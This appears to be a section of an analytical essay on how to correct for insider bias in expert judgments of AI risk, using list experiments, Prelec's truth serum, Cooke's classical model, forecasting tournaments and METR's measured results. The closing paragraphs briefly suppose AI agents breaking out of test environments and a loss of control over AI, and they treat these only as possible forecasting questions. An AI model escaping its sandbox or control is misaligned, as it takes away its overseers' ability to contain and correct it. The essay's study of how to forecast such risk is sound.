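A list experiment hides each person's answer from the organiser too. Everyone receives four harmless statements, such as "I have moved house in the past three years", and reports only how many are true. A random half of the group also receives a fifth, sensitive statement, such as "I think our next model is too dangerous to release." If the average count is 2.0 among people who received four statements and 2.3 among those who received five, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Anyone who reports five reveals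 that they agree with it, so the harmless statements must be chosen so that few people would agree with all four.

This secrecy makes the estimate less precise, because differences in how people answer the harmless statements obscure differences on the sensitive one. If half of the staff agree with each harmless statement, independently, the margin of error for a panel of sixteen is about 100 percentage points in either direction, which makes the result worthless. With 1,334 people, the number who answered Anthropic's survey on the economy, the margin is about 11 points. A direct question to the same number of people would have a margin of about 2.5 points if everyone answered honestly. A list experiment is therefore practical for a large company's whole staff, but not for an expert panel.

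Drazen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a way to reward honesty in 2004, which he called a "Bayesian truth serum". Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The main part of the score is

ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share for that answer)

People score well when their answer is more common than the group predicted, with the group's prediction taken as the geometric mean of individual predictions. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Prelec reasons that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately thinks a plant is dangerous therefore expects more colleagues to agree than someone who thinks it is safe would expect. That person should expect "dangerous" to be more common than the group predicts, and so expect to score best by giving that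 answer.

Suppose 40% of a large group answer "dangerous" and predict that 35% of the group will give that answer, while the other 60% answer "safe" and predict that only 20% will answer "dangerous". The geometric average of the predictions for "dangerous" is about 25%, so that answer scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. "Safe" scores about −0.20 because it is less common than people predicted.

The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes a large group, other members who are also honest, and members who start from the same general beliefs and differ only in what they have since observed. Insiders and outsiders may well start from different beliefs. In a panel of sixteen, one person's answer can also change the score. If the average prediction for "dangerous" is 20%, that answer scores −0.06 when three people give it and 0.22 when four do, so a member may gain more by guessing how a colleague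 will vote than by being honest. Later researchers have devised versions of the method for small groups, but the reward must still outweigh what a person could lose by being frank, and a $100 bonus is unlikely to persuade an employee who is worried about the value of shares worth far more.

### What an organiser should publish

Since none of these corrections works without assumptions, readers need enough information to test the assumptions themselves. Six items would cover most of what they need:

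| Item | What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | The list or rule, its date, and any relevant groups it leaves out | See whose views no weighting can recover |
| Invitations | How many people, who nominated them, what the invitation told them and what it offered to pay | Judge whom the invitation would attract |
| Refusals | How many declined, ignored the invitation or dropped out, by type of employer | Calculate how far the missing people could move the result |
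| Employers | Each member's employers now and over the past five years | Separate insiders from outsiders, including recent leavers |
| Financial stakes | Shares, fees and grants in broad bands, and whether they come from one company or several | Look for the pattern that Pham-Kanter found |
| Results by affiliation | The number, average and spread of answers in each group, before and after any follow-up or weighting | Apply their own target shares |

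Publishing the first-round answers matters most when the organiser followed up with some members, because readers can then see how much the follow-up changed their answers. The split by affiliation should also separate companies that make the technology from other firms, which the "industry" category in the AI surveys did not do.

These details can conflict with a promise of anonymity. If a panel has two outsiders and the organiser publishes their mean, each can work out the other's answer, and so can anyone who knows one of the answers. Using broad bands or recruiting more outsiders reduces the problem.

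## Corrections through testing the experts

Membership rules and reweighting both sort experts by who pays them. Performance weighting instead ignores who pays them and gives more weight to those who do best on test questions from the panel's field. A utility's engineer and an academic critic of nuclear power would start out equal, and either could end up with no influence.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, the best-known method of testing experts, in the 1980s. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, reviewed 45 panels that had used it, on subjects ranging from nuclear accidents to volcanoes and office rents. One of their conditions for a scientific method is that nobody judges an expert before scoring the answers.

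### How the classical model scores an expert

Experts answer test questions with ranges rather than single figures. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a panel on food poisoning. One question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. An expert might give 50, 150 and 600 as the 5%, 50% and 95% points. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true number is below 50, an even chance that it is below 150, and a 5% chance that it is above 600. The true number was 200, which lies between this expert's 50% and 95% points.

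The three points divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over ten questions, the true values should fall into those intervals about 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 times. The calibration score measures how far the actual counts depart from this pattern, starting with the statistic

2N Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and p is the probability the expert gave it. An empty interval adds nothing. The table applies the formula to three imaginary experts who each answered ten questions.

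| | Below 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% point | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7.3 | 0.06 |
| Second expert | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Third expert | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 14.7 | 0.002 |

For the first expert, the calculation is 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.1 ln 2) = 7.3. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Four of the first expert's ten ranges missed the true value, when only one should have, so the ranges were too narrow. The second expert missed once and scores far better. No expert can match the ideal pattern exactly with only ten questions, so the highest possible score is 0.83.

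The method appeals to people who worry about insiders because the organiser can give a low score to an expert who underestimates risk without knowing where that expert works. If the questions asked how often equipment had failed, the third expert's middle estimate was too low on nine of the ten, which reduces the score to 0.002.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The second measure, the information score, rewards narrow ranges. For one question it is

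Σ p ln(p / b)

where b is the share of the plausible range that each interval covers. The analyst sets the plausible range just wide enough to hold every expert's answers and the true value, with a small margin. If it runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score.

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their average information score across the questions. If the first expert in the table gave the narrow ranges and the second gave the wide ones, their weights would be 0.06 × 1.15 = 0.07 and 0.68 × 0.55 = 0.37. The second would have 84% of the total weight in a two-person panel. Calibration dominates because it can vary by a factor of thousands between experts, while information seldom varies by more than a small multiple.

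Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score. In 15 of the 45 panels, this gave a single expert all the weight. Cooke and Goossens tell clients that the other experts still matter, because they show whether the result would hold without the top-weighted expert.

The cut-off also helps keep experts honest. Cooke proved that, over many test questions, experts can expect the most weight if they state what they really believe. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether that incentive holds for each question separately, and the proof covers only the whole set. A bigger gap for insider panels is that nobody will ever score the answer to the organiser's real question. An employee could answer the test questions candidly, earn a large weight, and then use it to support a slanted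 estimate of the danger.

### Do tested panels do better?

Testing can help because experts differ noticeably in skill. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the 2020 paper, reports that only 140 of 530 experts in panels since 2006 had a calibration score above 0.05, though most panels included one or two who did. To see whether luck could explain the differences, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. Twenty of the 49 real panels had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, compared with the two or three expected by luck alone.

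Even if experts really differ in skill on the test questions, the weights may not help with other questions. Weights always look good on the questions that produced them, so an analyst has to set them with some questions and check them on the rest. Four such checks compared the weights with equal weighting, using the product of the two scores to measure success. Cooke (2008) reports the first result, which was Clemen's, and replies to it in *Response to discussants*. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested newer panels in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, and the 2020 paper added 16 more.

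| Comparison | How the analysts split the questions | Wins for performance weights | Odds of doing this well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | Left out one at a time | 9 of 14 | 1 in 5 |
| Cooke, 2008 | Halves, each predicting the other | 20 of 26 | 1 in 200 |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 80% to set weights, 20% to check | 26 of 33 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | The same | 42 of 49 | 1 in 5.5 million |

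Cooke argues that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to his method. If two experts disagree about a coin, one giving heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, then after five heads and five tails they have done equally well and deserve equal weight. If one tail is left out, the expert who favours heads seems four times as good, and the reweighted pair gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. The same happens whichever toss is left out. The objection is sound, but it was also convenient for Cooke. He invented the method and co-wrote both of the later papers in the table, which makes him an insider by the standards applied to other experts here.

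Other researchers have reported mixed results. Colson and Cooke describe two analyses by Lin and Cheng, who found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 panels but no significant advantage when they extended the work to 40. Eggstaff and colleagues tried almost every possible split of the questions in 62 panels and found a clear advantage for performance weights. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubt that unequal weights bring any significant benefit, because it is so hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Cooke replied in the same journal that their critique did not use the large public record of experts' performance.

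Performance weighting won in the table because its ranges were narrower. On questions that had not been used to set the weights, its average calibration score across the 49 panels was 0.43, lower than the 0.54 for equal weighting. Someone perfectly calibrated would average 0.5, so neither score is bad. A client who needs a usable range may be glad to accept a lower calibration score for a narrower range, but a nuclear regulator who remembers how overconfident earlier panels were might not.

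Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges rather than single estimates. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of turning a panel's answers into one figure. Combining the full ranges with equal weights cut the typical error by about a third compared with averaging everyone's middle estimate, and combining them with performance weights cut it by about two-fifths. In the ground beef example, the average of the 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, while both ways of combining their ranges gave a figure close to the true value of 200.

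Testing helps most when most of a panel makes the same mistake but at least one member does not. Eight experts estimated how fast radioactive particles settle on surfaces after an accident, and 13 of the 14 true values turned out to be above the panel's equally weighted middle estimate. Averaging could not remove an error that nearly everyone shared, and the equally weighted panel had a calibration score of 0.001. One member scored 0.52 and received all the weight. On another panel, which estimated how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts did badly, and so did every combination of their estimates. If an organiser invites only experts who share a blind spot, testing may reveal it, but nobody on the panel will have better estimates to use instead.

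Weights can also depend heavily on which questions the organiser asks. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. When the analysts set the weights using each of the 560 possible combinations of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight ranged from no weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

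### How AI forecasters have scored

AI offers plenty of questions for testing experts, because benchmark results arrive every few months. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests about current events). According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the 169 participants spent four months forecasting and debating. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports their results on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened on four of those questions, all about AI's results on well-known benchmarks.

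| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Yet across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, because the specialists did worse on others, such as the price of green hydrogen. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that existing trends would continue.

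AI has since gone far beyond those benchmarks. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, looked back over the previous 18 months and scored more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution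 to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

In Todd's ranking, the people with the most obvious motive to exaggerate made the most accurate predictions. They also had the best view of unreleased models and could spend money to help make their predictions come true. The ranking supports the argument that insiders know more, at least about what AI will soon be able to do, but it is one person's scorecard. Todd chose the items, was one of the forecasters he scored, and had published a 2025 article in which, according to critics, he accepted company hype uncritically. He is open about his misses and reports that in his two clear failures, he predicted slower progress than occurred.

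A deeper weakness is that the items were not independent. Almost all of them depended on whether AI would keep to its faster trend, which it did. If ten benchmark scores all exceed an expert's 95% point, the calibration formula counts ten separate failures and rates the expert very poorly. But if the ten scores always rise together, they amount to one failure, which a perfectly calibrated person would have one time in twenty. Cooke and Goossens met the same problem with Dutch dikes, where several measurements came from each station, and counted 47 test questions as ten when comparing the experts with those in other studies. A person who always expects fast progress would have done well in Todd's 18 months and badly in a slump, without being skilful in either case.

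The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel that could produce a longer record, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025, of whom 57 worked in industry, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. Another 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also answered. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes asking panellists again about a long-range forecast from the first round, made in summer 2025. Over several years, a panel like this could show whether industry staff really are better at forecasting AI, on questions that somebody else wrote. It is less useful for testing their forecasts of danger. In a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, one of the organisers explained that the institute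 mostly studies risk in separate projects, though later rounds would include some risk questions.

### Measuring instead of asking

Some of the questions that companies ask their staff have measurable answers. In its 2025 trial, METR asked experienced programmers how AI affected their speed. Before they started, they expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even less accurate, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

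These programmers had no product to defend, knew their own projects thoroughly, and were judging work they had just done, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The slowdown was measured with early 2025 tools, and METR's follow-up suggests that AI now saves time. But the trial is a good reason to distrust any estimate of AI's effect on productivity based on how helpful it feels, including the median 100% boost that Anthropic's staff reported.

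Records can replace such impressions. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which would have been hard to discover by surveying staff.

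However, readers cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. Without that evidence, readers must decide whether to trust METR, much as readers of the staff surveys must decide whether to trust Anthropic. METR is more credible because it does not sell the models, but Anthropic still controls which records an evaluator sees and what the public learns from them.

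### From test questions to catastrophe

Everything so far concerns questions whose answers become known within a few years. The probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is a different kind of quantity, and nobody has shown that people who are good at answering the short-term questions are also good at estimating it.

In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The specialists did better on AI progress, but that is not enough reason to trust their 3%. When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of long-run risks, the correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate forecasters believe about extinction, not that they are right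 about it.

In at least one study, Cooke's method improved the calibration of predictions that were later checked against real outcomes. Five property specialists at a Dutch investment firm answered 16 test questions about published office rents and then predicted the rents of the firm's own buildings. A year later, the analysts compared the predictions with what tenants had paid. Weighting the experts by their test answers gave a calibration score of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for equal weights. But the test questions closely resembled the predictions, which covered only a year. Performance weights can mislead when the match is worse. A panel on space debris had to estimate how many fragments had entered orbit in particular past years, which the experts had no reason to know, and performance weights were less well calibrated than equal ones.

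Cooke and Goossens say that if an organiser cannot find test questions that people agree are relevant, performance weighting is not feasible, and the organiser should settle for a survey of opinion or a panel balanced between interested groups. They also hold that a proper subject for experts will always have relevant measurements. Engineers estimating the chance of a meltdown can at least count failed pumps. The equivalent for a loss of control over AI is far from obvious, and a benchmark score is a weak candidate.

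Waiting for the outcome won't settle which experts to trust either. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years and another gives 10%. If the decade passes without one, the evidence favours the first expert by only 1.1 to one, because the first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%. Someone who initially trusted them equally should then favour the first by about 52 to 48. By contrast, the results on the Olympiad question alone favoured the specialists over the superforecasters by 3.7 to one. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but in the worst case nobody would survive to use it.

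Testing can narrow part of the disagreement. A good record of forecasting AI progress is a reason to listen to someone on the chance that anyone builds very powerful AI, but not on the chance that it then does terrible harm. If everyone agreed, based on such records, that the first chance was 90%, people who put the second anywhere from 1% to 50% would still have overall estimates of 0.9% to 45%.

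Organisers could ask test questions more closely related to the risk being assessed, such as how many times AI agents will break out of a test environment in the coming year, or how long a new safeguard will hold out against outside testers. Events like these recur, so organisers could score the answers and learn whether company staff underestimate their own systems' misbehaviour. They would still have to guess whether accuracy on these questions carries over to catastrophic risks. Nuclear engineers had decades of data on valves and pumps, but nobody could use it to determine which engineers to believe about meltdowns.
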